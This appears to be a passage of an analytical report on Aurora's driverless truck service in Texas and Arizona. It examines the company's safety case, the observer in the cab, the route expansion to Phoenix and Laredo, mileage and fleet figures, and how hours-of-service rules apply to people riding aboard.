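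Aurora's Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders that supports Urmson, who as chief executive is accountable for safety, made the final judgment. In 2024 Aurora hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety management system, the way the company reports and handles risks. The auditors spent two months reading documents and interviewing staff and gave a favorable opinion, but they did not judge whether the truck drove safely. A board of outside advisers, including a former head of the federal highway safety agency, met with Aurora every month but did not make the launch decision. Aurora also briefed at least six federal and state agencies in confidence, though these briefings did not amount to approval.

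The safety case is a sensible way to organize this much evidence, and it forced Aurora to write down what it had to prove. But it is weaker as a reason for anyone else to trust the truck, because Aurora wrote the requirements, ran the tests and evaluated the results.

### Dallas to Houston

The launch route was easy compared with what followed. It runs about 200 miles along Interstate 45 between terminals south of Dallas and north of Houston, and takes about three hours. Aurora restricted the trucks to daylight, clear weather and sustained winds of no more than 25 miles per hour. They pulled dry vans and refrigerated trailers for Uber Freight and Hirschbach.

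Besides highway, the trucks drove about five miles of industrial streets to reach the Houston terminal, Urmson said later in Aurora's *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Surface streets had been one of his reasons for postponing the launch the previous October, so those five miles were probably among the harder ones to validate.

Aurora announced the service on May 1. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas* reported that the service had by then covered 1,200 driverless miles, or six one-way trips. The company planned to extend it to El Paso and Phoenix by the end of the year. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their trucks, was "deeply skeptical", according to CDLLife's *Driverless semi trucks now deployed on I-45 have OOIDA “deeply skeptical”*.

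A week later Aurora had two trucks on the schedule and had logged more than 4,000 driverless miles. It told shareholders that it expected to have "tens of trucks" by the end of 2025.

### PACCAR asks for a person in front

The driver's seat stayed empty for less than three weeks. On May 16, Urmson announced that PACCAR had asked for a person in it. PACCAR made the request because of prototype parts in the base vehicle, which is the Peterbilt truck without the sensors and computers that Aurora adds. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) noted that Urmson did not elaborate on the parts.

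An observer had ridden in the back of the cab on some of the first driverless trips, and now moved to the front. Urmson wrote that Aurora was confident the truck did not need an observer there to operate safely, citing millions of tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles. He said the company had agreed to the change out of respect for a longtime partner.

This reply is not entirely satisfying, because Aurora's safety case covered the truck as well as the driving system. On May 8 Aurora told shareholders that it had validated and approved its launch trucks, including their backup brakes, steering and power. Eight days later it announced that PACCAR, the trucks' manufacturer, wanted someone at the wheel. PACCAR may have known something about the parts that made it less confident than Aurora, or it may have had a general policy for vehicles with unfinished parts, whatever the actual risk.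 Urmson favored the second explanation in July, when he told investors that the request was about PACCAR's "process". Neither company has published enough about the parts to settle the question.

PACCAR may have had doubts from the start. FreightWaves' *Aurora keeps person in the driver’s seat for driverless hauls* pointed out that the truck in Aurora's launch announcement was a Peterbilt with its logos masked. If PACCAR had been proud of the launch, it would presumably have wanted its name shown.

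The observer had no driving duties. A spokesperson told Trucking Dive that Aurora ran the software "as if there's nobody behind the wheel", unlike on the supervised runs to Phoenix. In July, Urmson said the trucks had needed no interventions.

The trucks were as automated after May 16 as before, but they were less convincing as a demonstration, because a person who can reach the brake may well press it in an emergency, even if that isn't their job. Urmson expected the observer to leave when PACCAR launched a truck designed for self-driving, but he gave no date. He called the cost in the meantime trivial. That was true with three trucks on the road, but putting an observer in each of several hundred trucks would defeat the purpose of the business.

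### Night driving

Aurora validated night driving in July 2025, earlier than planned. This mattered more for the routes west than for Houston. The daytime-only rule had left each truck about eight hours a day, according to David Maday, Aurora's finance chief, which was enough for one 400-mile round trip to Houston in dry weather. It was not enough to reach El Paso, let alone Phoenix. Without night driving, a truck bound for Phoenix would have had to park at dusk and lost its advantage over a human driver.

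Cameras work less well in the dark, so Aurora had to show that its system could still recognize what it needed to from poorer images. Urmson said a person lying in the road was harder to handle at night than by day, and harder still in rain.

Aurora said its long-range lidar detects objects in the dark more than 450 meters (1,476 feet) away, up to 11 seconds sooner than a human driver would. A truck at 65 miles per hour covers about 1,050 feet in 11 seconds, so the human driver in this comparison would notice the object only when it was about 430 feet away. FMCSA's cautious figure for stopping distance is 600 feet, so the driver might hit the object. Because Aurora said "up to," this is its most favorable case, perhaps a dark object on an unlit road. Even so, the lidar probably does give the truck an advantage, and a larger one at night than by day.

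### Supervised hauls to Phoenix

Werner extended its supervised Fort Worth–El Paso hauls to Phoenix in April. Aurora opened its Phoenix terminal in June, a simple site designed much like the customer yards that the trucks would later serve. By July Hirschbach was also using the Phoenix lane, and some of its loads traveled from Houston through Dallas and El Paso to Phoenix, according to Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

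Aurora called these hauls "autonomous", but they had safety operators in the driver's seat. The hauls gave engineers data about the road and let customers fit the trucks into their schedules. They could not demonstrate the 15-hour trip with one person aboard, because Aurora holds its operators to the hours-of-service rules.

Aurora had designed its safety case so that a new route would require only "incremental validation". Most of the evidence from Dallas–Houston still applies in West Texas, since a lane change is much the same on I-20 as on I-45. Engineers then have to validate only what is different, which saves a lot of work provided they identify all the differences.

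### El Paso, in one direction

In the third week of October 2025, Aurora began driverless hauls from Fort Worth to El Paso. The route was three times as long as the one to Houston, and the company had identified several differences between the two.

Aurora had to validate the truck's response to dust storms before it could open the lane. In a dust storm outside Midland, radar and long-range lidar detected objects at twice the range of the cameras, according to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

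Another was a Border Patrol station between El Paso and Fort Worth. Urmson said in July that the trucks already handled it under supervision but that Aurora still had to validate this. Inland checkpoints generally stop traffic heading away from the border, which may be why Aurora opened only the westbound direction to driverless trucks in October. Trucks presumably returned to Fort Worth with a safety operator in charge.

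A third difference was that some customers use "super single" tires, where one wide tire replaces the pair at each end of an axle. Before the launch, customers had told Aurora that these didn't matter much, but they turned out to matter once the driverless service was running. If one tire of a pair bursts, the other can carry some of the load, but a super single has no second tire beside it. Aurora had to prove that the truck could detect a blowout or a puncture and respond correctly.

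Hirschbach and Russell Transport both used the new lane, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. The same month, the US Department of Transportation allowed Aurora to use flashing lights on the cab instead of the reflective triangles a driver would set out on the road.

### More trucks, but not more miles

Aurora's driverless fleet grew from one truck in April to three in July, five in October and ten in December. Aurora had promised "tens of trucks", and it is debatable whether ten qualifies. In October Urmson described the goal as "10-plus", which ten barely meets.

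Maday had advised investors to measure progress in miles instead, because one truck can make several trips a day. The table below gives daily averages calculated from the totals Aurora announced.

| Date | Total driverless miles | Miles per day since the previous date | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | 20,000 | about 310 | 3 (July) |
| Early September | 50,000 | about 450 | not announced |
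| Early October | 100,000 | about 1,400 | 5 (late October) |
| End of January 2026 | 250,000 | about 1,300 | 10 (December) |

The total doubled in the five weeks before early October, which Aurora called a "material acceleration". The daily average then stopped rising, even though the fleet doubled. The small drop from 1,400 to 1,300 isn't meaningful because the totals are round numbers, but twice as many trucks should have produced a visible increase.

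There are innocent explanations. The trucks could not yet drive themselves in rain, and the El Paso lane was open in only one direction. Aurora also needed trucks for testing, and some of the ten may have joined late in the period. Still, by Maday's own measure, the service grew quickly until October and then leveled off for almost four months.

Aurora's busiest truck covered nearly 18,000 driverless miles in one month, according to the company, or about 600 miles a day. At the speed of the Houston run, that takes nine hours. A human driver can legally drive nine hours in a day, but the weekly limit rules out doing so every day for a month, so the truck's advantage that month came mostly from running every day. Ten trucks at that pace would have covered 6,000 miles a day, more than four times the whole fleet's average that winter.

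### Phoenix slips into 2026

In July Aurora said it was still on track to offer driverless service to both El Paso and Phoenix by the end of the year. In an October 28 letter, it told shareholders that validation for Phoenix was nearly complete and that the software release would follow in January 2026, but did not mention that this was later than promised.

The same release was to include the return trip from El Paso and driving in rain and heavy wind, two more abilities that Aurora had promised for 2025. Bundling them may have delayed the Phoenix launch by a few weeks, if the lane was ready before the weather work was. Urmson had told investors in July that anyone who rode through rain in one of the trucks would wonder why Aurora hadn't launched driving in rain yet. He said the company still had to validate it thoroughly and fix any problems it found.

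A delay of a few weeks is minor compared with the earlier ones, which had pushed the first driverless haul from late 2023 to April 2025. It is also a better sign than launching on time with validation unfinished. But Aurora ended 2025 with only one direction of the El Paso lane open and no driverless service beyond El Paso. The trucks that reached Phoenix that December still had safety operators at the wheel.

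## February 2026: what Aurora announced and what the trucks did

Aurora opened the Phoenix lane to driverless trucks with its fourth software release since the launch, announced on February 11, 2026, with its 2025 results. The earlier releases had covered the Houston run, night driving and the trip to El Paso. This one added the road from El Paso to Phoenix, the return trips, and driving in rain, fog and heavy wind. Aurora ran more than four million tests on the release before clearing it (Aurora, 2026).

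Aurora named Hirschbach, a coast-to-coast carrier, as an early customer on the lane. But Hirschbach had been sending loads to Phoenix in trucks with safety operators aboard since the previous summer, so its mention in the release doesn't show that a driverless truck had carried any freight there.

### Ten routes, counted one way

Aurora planned to expand its driverless network from three routes to ten. It counts each direction as a separate route, so the original three were Dallas to Houston, Houston to Dallas, and Fort Worth to El Paso. The seven new routes were El Paso to Fort Worth and both directions between El Paso and Phoenix, Fort Worth and Phoenix, and Dallas and Laredo.

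The Fort Worth–Phoenix routes add no road to this network because they join the two shorter routes end to end. The Laredo routes were not driverless yet. Aurora's release counted them in the driverless network but also listed a Dallas–Laredo run as supervised. In the shareholder letter, Aurora wrote that it hoped to validate the Laredo routes by the end of the quarter. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) correctly described the expansion as still to come, reporting that Aurora was "about to triple" the network.

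Miles are a fairer measure of the network's growth than routes. Before February, Aurora had approved its trucks to drive themselves over about 1,000 miles, counting each direction separately: 200 each way to Houston and 600 out to El Paso. The release raised the total to about 2,400. Aurora validated the Laredo routes, a little over 400 miles each way, at the end of March, as its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) later confirmed. They brought the total to about 3,200, so the network did triple, but about seven weeks after the announcement.

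### Two short legs, one long lane

Aurora got its Fort Worth–Phoenix route by validating two shorter ones, Fort Worth to El Paso and El Paso to Phoenix. At 60 miles per hour, the 600 miles to El Paso take 10 hours and the 400 or so from there to Phoenix take a little under 7. A person may legally drive for 11 hours before resting, which is enough for either leg but not for both. A solo driver therefore has to stop and rest along the way, unless the carrier has a fresh driver waiting in El Paso, while a driverless truck can continue.

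The 1,000-mile lane is a smaller engineering step than its length suggests. Months earlier, Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Launches Driverless Runs Between Fort Worth and El Paso* (2025) described trucks driving themselves along the "long, flat" eastern leg. The new work was the road west of El Paso and the trip back east, which passes the Border Patrol station. Joining the legs mostly adds time. The sensors have to stay clean and the hardware has to keep working for 15 hours or more instead of 10, and the truck is more likely to run into bad weather.

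### Rain, fog and heavy wind

Bad weather of all kinds constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025. The company didn't say whether "constrained" meant canceling trips, delaying them or putting a safety operator in charge. In an earlier post about storms, Aurora described working with customers to schedule hauls for clear conditions.

A carrier can schedule a three-hour run to Houston around the weather, but this is much harder over 1,000 miles. Suppose bad weather closes each of the Phoenix lane's two legs one day in five, independently of the other. The whole lane is then open on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of days, and the carrier loses more than a third of its departures. Few shippers would rely on such a service, so it made sense for Aurora to release the lane and the weather software together.

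Had the new software removed the constraint entirely, the trucks' available time would have risen from 60 percent to 100 percent, an increase of two-thirds, but the real gain must have been smaller. Snow and ice were not on the list, so Texas's occasional winter storms remained outside the operating domain. In May, Aurora told shareholders that its next release would add "more severe rain" and the full range of complex highway construction. A truck bound for Phoenix in February could therefore still encounter a downpour or work zone it was not approved to drive through.

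Trucks also drive more slowly in the rain. Aurora's video *Delivering a commercial service year-round* shows one keeping its speed down and leaving extra room for other drivers. A truck that drove 200 miles of the route at 50 miles per hour instead of 67 would reach Phoenix an hour later.

### Maps from a single drive

The new software also changed how Aurora makes its maps. Staff used to draw in the lanes, signs and traffic lights by hand. Now a person drives a new route once, and software generates much of this detail from the data. Aurora's press release described new maps that need "little to no human assistance", but the shareholder letter claimed this only for "portions of the map". Neither document gives an error rate or the amount of staff time saved.

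The Laredo lane is the best evidence that Aurora had become faster at opening lanes. Aurora validated it within six weeks of the first supervised runs, whereas Phoenix had taken about ten months from Werner's first supervised hauls in April 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because Phoenix had to wait for night driving, El Paso and the weather software, and Laredo could reuse all of that work.

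Faster mapping matters more for the streets at either end of the Phoenix lane than for the lane itself, where it did little because trucks had been driving the route under supervision for most of a year. In February, Aurora's runs to customers' sites, including those hauling one large carrier's loads from its Phoenix facility, still needed a safety operator. For a driverless haul between terminals, a human driver presumably had to bring the trailer to one terminal and collect it from the other. John Dixon, a trucker interviewed by FOX 10 Phoenix, objected that "you can't get to where we got to go most of the time", which was largely true of the driverless service that month.

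The legal limit on driving time can matter on short routes too. In one of the supervised jobs, Aurora planned to haul sand for Detmar Logistics over a 60-mile route in West Texas for more than 20 hours a day. Each trip takes little more than an hour, but no single driver could legally keep that schedule.

### The nonstop trip that outlets reported

Several outlets reported that a truck had already driven to Phoenix without stopping. Landes wrote in *Aurora’s Driverless Trucks Just Shattered the 1,000-Mile Barrier* that a driverless truck had completed the trip in about 15 hours. Supercar Blondie's *Aurora driverless trucks perform something humans legally can't do* made the same claim, and TechSpot called the route the longest continuous run of driverless trucking in the United States. InsideEVs reported only that the software "will also enable" trucks to drive the route without mandatory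 breaks.

Aurora did not announce a 15-hour driverless trip in February 2026. Its release and shareholder letter give no date, load or arrival time for one, and neither mentions 15 hours. Trucking Dive took that figure from Aurora's review of the first quarter of 2025, which gave it as "more than 15 hours of continuous driving", and the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025) repeated it that August. Every truck on the route had a safety operator at the time. The figure describes how long the drive takes, so it can't be the recorded time of a driverless run in 2026.

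Aurora's answers to Overdrive are further evidence that the trucks did not run nonstop. A spokesperson said the observers' lunch and toilet breaks would "no longer be necessary" once trucks ran without observers, which suggests the trucks were still stopping for those breaks.

It isn't clear how the trucks stopped for these breaks. In May, Aurora had only recently begun supervised tests of refueling at truck stops and driving through weigh stations, so in February the Aurora Driver probably could not pull into a truck stop by itself. The observer may have driven the last few hundred yards, or the truck may have stopped at a terminal along the way.

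With a half-hour lunch break and two ten-minute stops, the 15-hour trip would have taken 15 hours and 50 minutes, still almost 10 hours less than a solo driver needs. The outlets misreported what happened, but their mistake hardly changes the lane's value to a shipper.

In February, Aurora began driverless service with an observer aboard on the Fort Worth–Phoenix route, which is too long for one driver to complete in a single shift. The trucks were capable of driving it nonstop with nobody in the cab, but were not yet doing so. Aurora planned to remove the observer in the second quarter by switching to new trucks, which it launched in July, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

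### Does the law limit an observer?

One observer can legally ride the whole way to Phoenix only if riding doesn't count as driving. Overdrive asked John Sova, a roadside inspection specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of officials who enforce truck safety rules. Sova said it depends on the person's job. A Level 4 truck can reach a safe stop by itself, so he said an observer has "no interaction with the vehicle" and is exempt from the hours-of-service limits. The limits do apply if the truck is still being tested and the person is there to intervene.

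CDLLife (2026) cited a TechCrunch report that the trucks had a "human safety driver" on board. The term matters because, by Sova's test, a safety driver would have to stop after 11 hours, somewhere in New Mexico.

The regulation supports Sova on one point. Every limit in section 395.3, FMCSA's main rule for freight drivers, restricts only driving. After the 14-hour window closes, for example, a driver may not drive but may still unload the truck or do paperwork. An observer can therefore legally work for 15 hours or longer, as long as they don't drive after the limits run out.

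It is less clear whether an observer's time counts as driving. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines driving time as "all time spent at the driving controls of a commercial motor vehicle in operation". Aurora's observers had sat in the driver's seat since PACCAR asked for a person there in May 2025. Read literally, the definition covers their whole trip.

Older guidance gives this reading some support. FMCSA's *Is time spent operating controls in a CMV* (1997) covers drivers who operate other equipment from the cab, such as a trash compactor. A driver seated at the controls who can operate the equipment and drive at the same time must record that time as driving. An observer in that seat can also drive, although the agency was writing about people whose job was to drive.

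When FMCSA (2019) asked for comments on possible new rules for self-driving trucks, its preliminary view was that time "at the controls", in the driver's seat or remotely, should count as driving. It also thought that time spent working aboard without responsibility for taking control should count as on duty but not driving. An observer in the driver's seat fits both descriptions.

The truck maker Navistar raised a similar problem, arguing that a person who performs only non-driving tasks should not count as a driver "simply by riding" in the truck. It asked for further guidance, according to FreightWaves' *Driverless trucks debated ahead of proposed regulations*. FMCSA had scheduled a proposed rule on automated trucks for August 2026 but missed that date, Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

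Sova's reading is more sensible. The limits exist to keep tired people from driving, and someone who sits in the driver's seat with no duty to drive doesn't pose that risk. But the exemption depends on Aurora's description of the job, and an inspector who took the definition literally could disagree.

Aurora also told Overdrive that observers remain subject to "on-duty" rules. According to the compliance company J. J. Keller, on-duty time includes nearly all time spent in a commercial truck, apart from certain kinds of rest. In a close parallel, FMCSA's *Hours of Service Definitions* (2020) requires a driving instructor who occasionally drives to record all training time as on duty. Observing likewise reduces the time available for driving later, but section 395.3 doesn't limit how long someone can observe. The lunch and toilet breaks were Aurora's own policy.

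In its 2019 notice, FMCSA suggested that a person in the bunk of a truck that is driving itself could record the time as a team driver would. Seven hours in the bunk would then count toward an observer's legally required rest, while seven hours in the driver's seat would count as working time, even though the observer would have just as little to do there.

An observer who comes on duty at 6 a.m. may not drive after 8 p.m., but a truck that leaves at 6 and stops for 50 minutes of breaks reaches Phoenix at 9:50 p.m. Texas time. For almost the last two hours of the trip, the observer in the driver's seat could not legally take over. If the truck breaks down and pulls over at 9, someone else has to drive it the rest of the way.

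### A longer lane, fewer trucks

Aurora had cut its driverless fleet by the time it announced the lane. It told shareholders that it had ten driverless trucks in December and had "strategically reduced" the number in early 2026 to free up capacity for validating lanes and to prepare for its next generation of hardware. It didn't give the new number or say how many trucks served Phoenix. A photo caption in Overdrive mentioned Aurora deploying "a truck" on the lane, but this was probably loose wording rather than a count.

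The mileage figures at least give an upper limit on the number of trips. Aurora's driverless total passed 250,000 miles in January and 370,000 in April, a gain of 120,000 miles in about three months. That equals about 120 one-way trips between Fort Worth and Phoenix, but the trucks also hauled freight on other routes, so the true number was almost certainly lower.

That gain works out to about 1,300 miles a day, the same as the previous winter's average, even though the trucks could now drive in rain and return from El Paso without a safety operator. The longer network had not yet produced more driverless freight overall, at least in part because the fleet was smaller. Aurora credited the growth in miles to "very strong utilization with a leaner active fleet", which is fair if each truck was being used more than before.

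Aurora's best example of high utilization was the driverless trucks it ran for Werner, which averaged more than 4,000 miles a week on a route Aurora didn't name. At highway speeds, 4,000 miles take 60 to 67 hours, so the trucks were probably parked for more than half of the week. A truck running around the clock between Fort Worth and Phoenix could make nine trips a week, or about 9,000 miles, if each trip took 15 hours and refueling and changing trailers took three hours at each end.

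Most of Aurora's freight still moved under supervision. The company's commercial miles, which include supervised hauls, rose from 4.5 million at the end of January to 5.3 million at the end of April. About 15 percent of those additional 800,000 miles were driverless.

### The "first company" claim

According to Aurora's release, the validated lane was "positioning Aurora as the first company to autonomously haul freight" on a route well beyond the legal limits. Whether this is true depends partly on what "autonomously" means. In 2025, Aurora called its supervised hauls on this lane "autonomous". By that definition, it had already been hauling freight to Phoenix autonomously for most of a year, and Plus had gone much farther in 2019 with a safety driver aboard.

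Aurora's claim is much stronger if "autonomously" means driverless. Plus and Waymo kept people in the cab to supervise their trucks, and TuSimple's run with nobody aboard covered only about 80 miles. Aurora described itself in its shareholder letter as the only company running driverless heavy trucks commercially on public roads in the United States. A rival would have needed such a service to beat Aurora to a 1,000-mile route.

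The word "positioning" is still a hedge because it could describe a company that is ready to be first or one that already has been. Trucking Dive (2026) kept the hedge and attributed the claim to Aurora, although it also wrote that the company had "proved" its capabilities on the route. Aurora could settle the matter by publishing the departure and arrival times of one driverless load from Fort Worth to Phoenix, but neither its February announcement nor its May letter to shareholders included them.

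## Removing the observer, March to December 2026

Aurora planned to remove the observer by switching to different trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Aurora Heads into 2026 with Big Plans on Tap* (2025) reported that Aurora was fitting its system to International LT tractors in Pittsburgh in the autumn of 2025. Aurora intended to haul freight in them without an observer in the second quarter of 2026, after closing a safety case for them. On May 6, 2026, it told shareholders that the launch was "imminent" and still due that quarter, although it had not finished validating the new hardware on roads, on test tracks and in the lab.

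The quarter ended on June 30, and Aurora (2026) announced the launch on July 22, about three weeks late. Urmson did not mention the missed date in his prepared remarks on the quarterly investor call a week later (Aurora, 2026). Most likely, the work took longer than planned. In May the company had eight weeks left to finish work on new sensors, a new computer, a new truck and a new software release, and it took eleven. The delay was small for a company whose first driverless haul came more than a year late, but it left only five months to build up a fleet that Aurora had promised would exceed 200 driverless trucks by the end of December.

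Lockridge said the new trucks started on the Dallas–Houston route. On the call, Maday told investors that a handful of the trucks were by then driving themselves on several routes.

### A kilometer of warning

Aurora calls the combination of its new hardware, new software and the International truck Aurora Driver 2. The main change in the sensors is the range of FirstLight, the long-range lidar, which Aurora raised from more than 450 meters to one kilometer. The company says this gives the truck more than 34 seconds to react at highway speeds. One kilometer is 3,281 feet, so at 65 miles per hour the truck reaches a stationary object in

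3,281 ft ÷ 95.3 ft/s ≈ 34.4 seconds.

The truck needs part of that time to stop. If stopping takes 600 feet, FMCSA's cautious figure, the truck can hold its speed for 28 seconds before it must brake, compared with about 9 seconds with the older lidar. A car coming the wrong way at 65 miles per hour halves the total warning time, so the two vehicles would meet in 17 seconds if neither slowed.

A sensor that detects something at one kilometer may not be able to identify it or locate it precisely. The light returning from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, so at a kilometer the lidar receives about a fifth of what it would at 450 meters. A 12-foot highway lane spans only about 0.2 degrees at that distance. A small error in direction, or a slight bend in the road that is misplaced on the map, could make a trailer parked on the shoulder appear to be in the truck's lane. The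 extra distance is still useful because the truck can begin to slow gently or plan a lane change while it collects better measurements. It is most useful on the flat, straight stretches of West Texas. In traffic around El Paso or Tucson, the truck will rarely have a clear view of a kilometer of road.

### Built for a million miles

Aurora designed the new kit of sensors and computers to last one million miles, or about 1,000 one-way trips between Fort Worth and Phoenix. The trucks Aurora ran for Werner in the spring were each on pace for 225,000 miles a year, so a kit would last almost four and a half years at that rate. Urmson said in July that the company had been testing the units for months. No truck could have driven close to a million miles in that time, so the figure is a design target, presumably based on laboratory tests of how parts wear.

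The kit also has a more efficient computer and better sensor cleaning. The cleaning matters more without an observer, because nobody is in the front seat to notice a lens that the nozzles have failed to clear. Aurora expects the sensors, computers and other driving-system hardware, excluding the tractor, to cost less than half as much as the first generation.

In May, Aurora was working on software to let its trucks change their route during a trip. If I-10 is closed in New Mexico, a human driver can look for another highway, but a driverless truck can use only roads in its operating domain and has to wait if there is no approved detour. These waits will happen more often on longer routes.

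### Why the observer could leave

PACCAR had asked for the observer because the base truck contained prototype parts, so none of these improvements, including the lidar with twice the range, explains why the observer could leave.

The base truck changed. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Roush, an engineering and manufacturing company, installs redundant systems and Aurora's hardware in the International tractors. The duplicated systems on the first-generation trucks included steering, braking and power. Aurora closed its safety case for both the truck and the hardware before the launch, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Aurora scales driverless operations with new International LT Series trucks*.

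Aurora's relationship with the truck maker also differs, which is probably the larger part of the explanation. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reported that Aurora had purchased the International tractors, while it has partnerships with PACCAR and Volvo to build self-driving trucks in their factories. Aurora always described the observer as "partner-requested", and on the International trucks it seems to have had no partner with the same standing to request one.

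On July 28, six days after Aurora launched the Internationals, PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora plans to retire its Peterbilts and bring the brand back later with third-generation hardware. The parts supplier AUMOVIO is developing that hardware with Aurora and will manufacture it. Aurora and PACCAR are working out how to launch it on a future PACCAR truck.

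This solution removes a check by PACCAR, one of the few outside companies that could make Aurora more cautious, whether or not its concern about the parts was justified. Aurora now pays the company that installs the backups, and Aurora itself judges in its safety case whether they are good enough. Urmson told investors that Aurora had "third-party validation" for the safety case, but in his prepared remarks he did not identify the third party or explain what it had examined.

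### An empty driver's seat and an occupied back seat

Aurora usually describes the new service as running "without a person behind the wheel", which does not always mean the cab is empty. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the trucks would be truly driverless, but that a roadside assistance specialist might sometimes sit in the back on longer routes. The specialist handles problems such as a blown tire and does not monitor the driving. If a truck has a problem with nobody aboard, it pulls over by itself and Aurora sends someone to fix it.

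Fort Worth–Phoenix is the longest route in the network, so it is the most likely to have a specialist aboard. That would be a sensible precaution, because a truck that stops with a flat tire west of Deming could wait hours for help, and a delay of a few hours would use up much of its ten-hour lead over a solo driver.

Moving the observer to the back seat also removes most of the legal doubt about the role, which arose because the observer sat at the driving controls. A specialist can therefore ride all the way to Phoenix, and there is no strong argument that the 11-hour limit applies.

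But a specialist needs food and toilet breaks as much as an observer does, so the truck may still have to stop on a 15-hour trip. Aurora would also still be sending one person with each load, which is much of what it wanted to avoid.

### Has an empty truck reached Phoenix?

Aurora (2026) reported its new fleet, new customers and production plans in its second-quarter results release in July, but neither the release nor Urmson's prepared remarks mentioned a full trip between Fort Worth and Phoenix with nobody aboard. They therefore include no date or customer for such a trip, and no travel time to compare with the 15 hours Aurora had given for the drive. A truck may have made the trip with nobody aboard after July, or earlier without Aurora announcing it.

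Refueling was one obstacle to making such trips routine. On the July call, Aurora described pilot tests, still supervised, in which truck-stop staff fill the tank after the Aurora Driver steers to the pump. In a later version, the truck would automatically notify the staff on arrival. Aurora had put the range of its earlier trucks at roughly 1,000 miles, about the length of the route. A truck with no one aboard that ran low on fuel in New Mexico would have needed someone to meet it, or a stop at a site where Aurora had its own staff.

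The best documented use of the new arrangement is on a much shorter route. By the end of July, Aurora was hauling sand for Detmar Logistics with nobody behind the wheel, using I-20 between Detmar's site in Midland and a mine at Monahans. That stretch of highway makes up roughly 60 miles of the Fort Worth–Phoenix route. Aurora did not say whether anyone was in the back of the trucks.

These runs also reach customers' own sites without a safety operator, which the Phoenix service did not do in February. Aurora had to validate a special trailer to carry the sand, which Urmson said took little extra work. He told investors that the company would prioritize such deliveries as the new fleet grew. A driverless truck that goes from door to door may be worth more to a shipper than one that covers 1,000 miles but needs a human driver at both ends.

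### New customers and the road to Laredo

Hirschbach was the first customer Aurora named on the Phoenix lane. The carrier Value Truck signed up in the second quarter of 2026 and planned to begin on two lanes, Fort Worth–Phoenix and Dallas–Laredo. Its agreement is for what Aurora calls Transportation as a Service, in which Aurora owns and runs the trucks and charges for hauling the freight. Urmson described Value Truck's plans in the future tense, so the agreement is evidence of demand for the lane but does not show that any of Value Truck's loads had reached Phoenix.

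Another carrier, Charger Logistics, chose to start only on the Dallas–Laredo route, which Aurora had opened to driverless trucks at the end of March. Laredo is on the Mexican border, and Urmson said that companies moving production closer to the United States were sending more freight through it than ever before. One person can legally drive the route in a day, so both carriers found the service attractive there without needing a truck that could exceed the limit on driving time.

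By May, Aurora had seven driverless customers, including McLane, which supplies restaurants and convenience stores. Aurora had also begun supervised runs with Volvo between Dallas and Oklahoma City. These runs brought its network to 12 routes, counting each direction separately. Ten of those routes were driverless in July.

### From 25 trucks to 200

Urmson told investors on July 29 that Aurora had about 25 trucks operating, a handful of them Internationals. That count probably included trucks with safety operators. On the same call, Maday said that the 20 to 25 Internationals due by the end of September would be the largest number of dedicated commercial trucks Aurora had ever had, which would make little sense if 25 driverless trucks were already operating.

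The rest of the fleet depends on Roush, which fits out the trucks at a plant used only for Aurora's vehicles. Each truck moves from station to station, as on an assembly line. Aurora expected the plant to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or about 19 a week, in October. The spokeswoman said it would be 20 a week by the end of the year.

Aurora's chance of reaching its target depends on whether Roush reaches 20 trucks a week in October or only at the end of the year. To grow from 25 trucks at the end of September to 200 at the end of December, Aurora needs 175 more in 13 weeks, or 13 to 14 a week. If Roush's output rises steadily from almost nothing to 20 a week over the whole quarter, it will deliver about 130 trucks, and the fleet will end the year at about 155. If output reaches 20 a week by the end of October, Roush will deliver about 220, and the fleet will end the year at about 245.

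Ryan Sigdahl, an analyst at Craig-Hallum, asked why a plant that could build 250 trucks a quarter would not give Aurora more than 200. Urmson replied that a new production line takes time to reach full speed and that there might be problems along the way. Maday said that Aurora was matching the number of trucks to its supply of hardware kits, so a shortage of kits could also limit the fleet. Urmson said Aurora had already allocated all 200 trucks, so a lack of customers apparently would not limit it.

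Aurora also can't easily make up a shortfall with Volvos, because Volvo did not plan to start driverless operations until the first quarter of 2027. Urmson said the year-end fleet would consist entirely of International and Volvo trucks, so if both companies keep to their plans, all 200 driverless trucks in December must be Internationals. The July figures show how Aurora planned to reach 200, but not how many trucks it had by December or how many of those were assigned to Phoenix.

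### Fewer driverless miles a day

Aurora's driverless trucks had covered nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June, up from 370,000 in April. That is between about 780 and 1,150 miles a day, depending on the date of the April figure, compared with about 1,300 over the previous winter. Daily mileage therefore fell while Aurora was adding customers and just after it opened the Laredo lane. At the middle of the 780-to-1,150 range, the whole driverless fleet drove about as far each day as one truck does on a single trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix.

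The obvious cause is that Aurora had taken trucks out of service early in the year to prepare for the new fleet. Aurora expected the mileage to "accelerate meaningfully" as Roush delivered more of the new trucks. If 200 trucks each drove the 4,000 miles a week that Aurora reported for the Werner trucks, the fleet would cover 800,000 miles a week, almost twice what the driverless fleet had driven in its first 14 months.

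Nearly 99 percent of Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles to the end of June 2026 had a person in the driver's seat, though this doesn't mean that those people did any driving. Aurora had logged a little over 6,000 driverless miles when it announced in May 2025 that the observer would move to the front, and the trucks without an observer arrived only in July 2026. When the Internationals started work, the company was returning to a kind of operation it had tried for less than three weeks, on one route and in good weather.

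### Who is aboard the other companies' trucks

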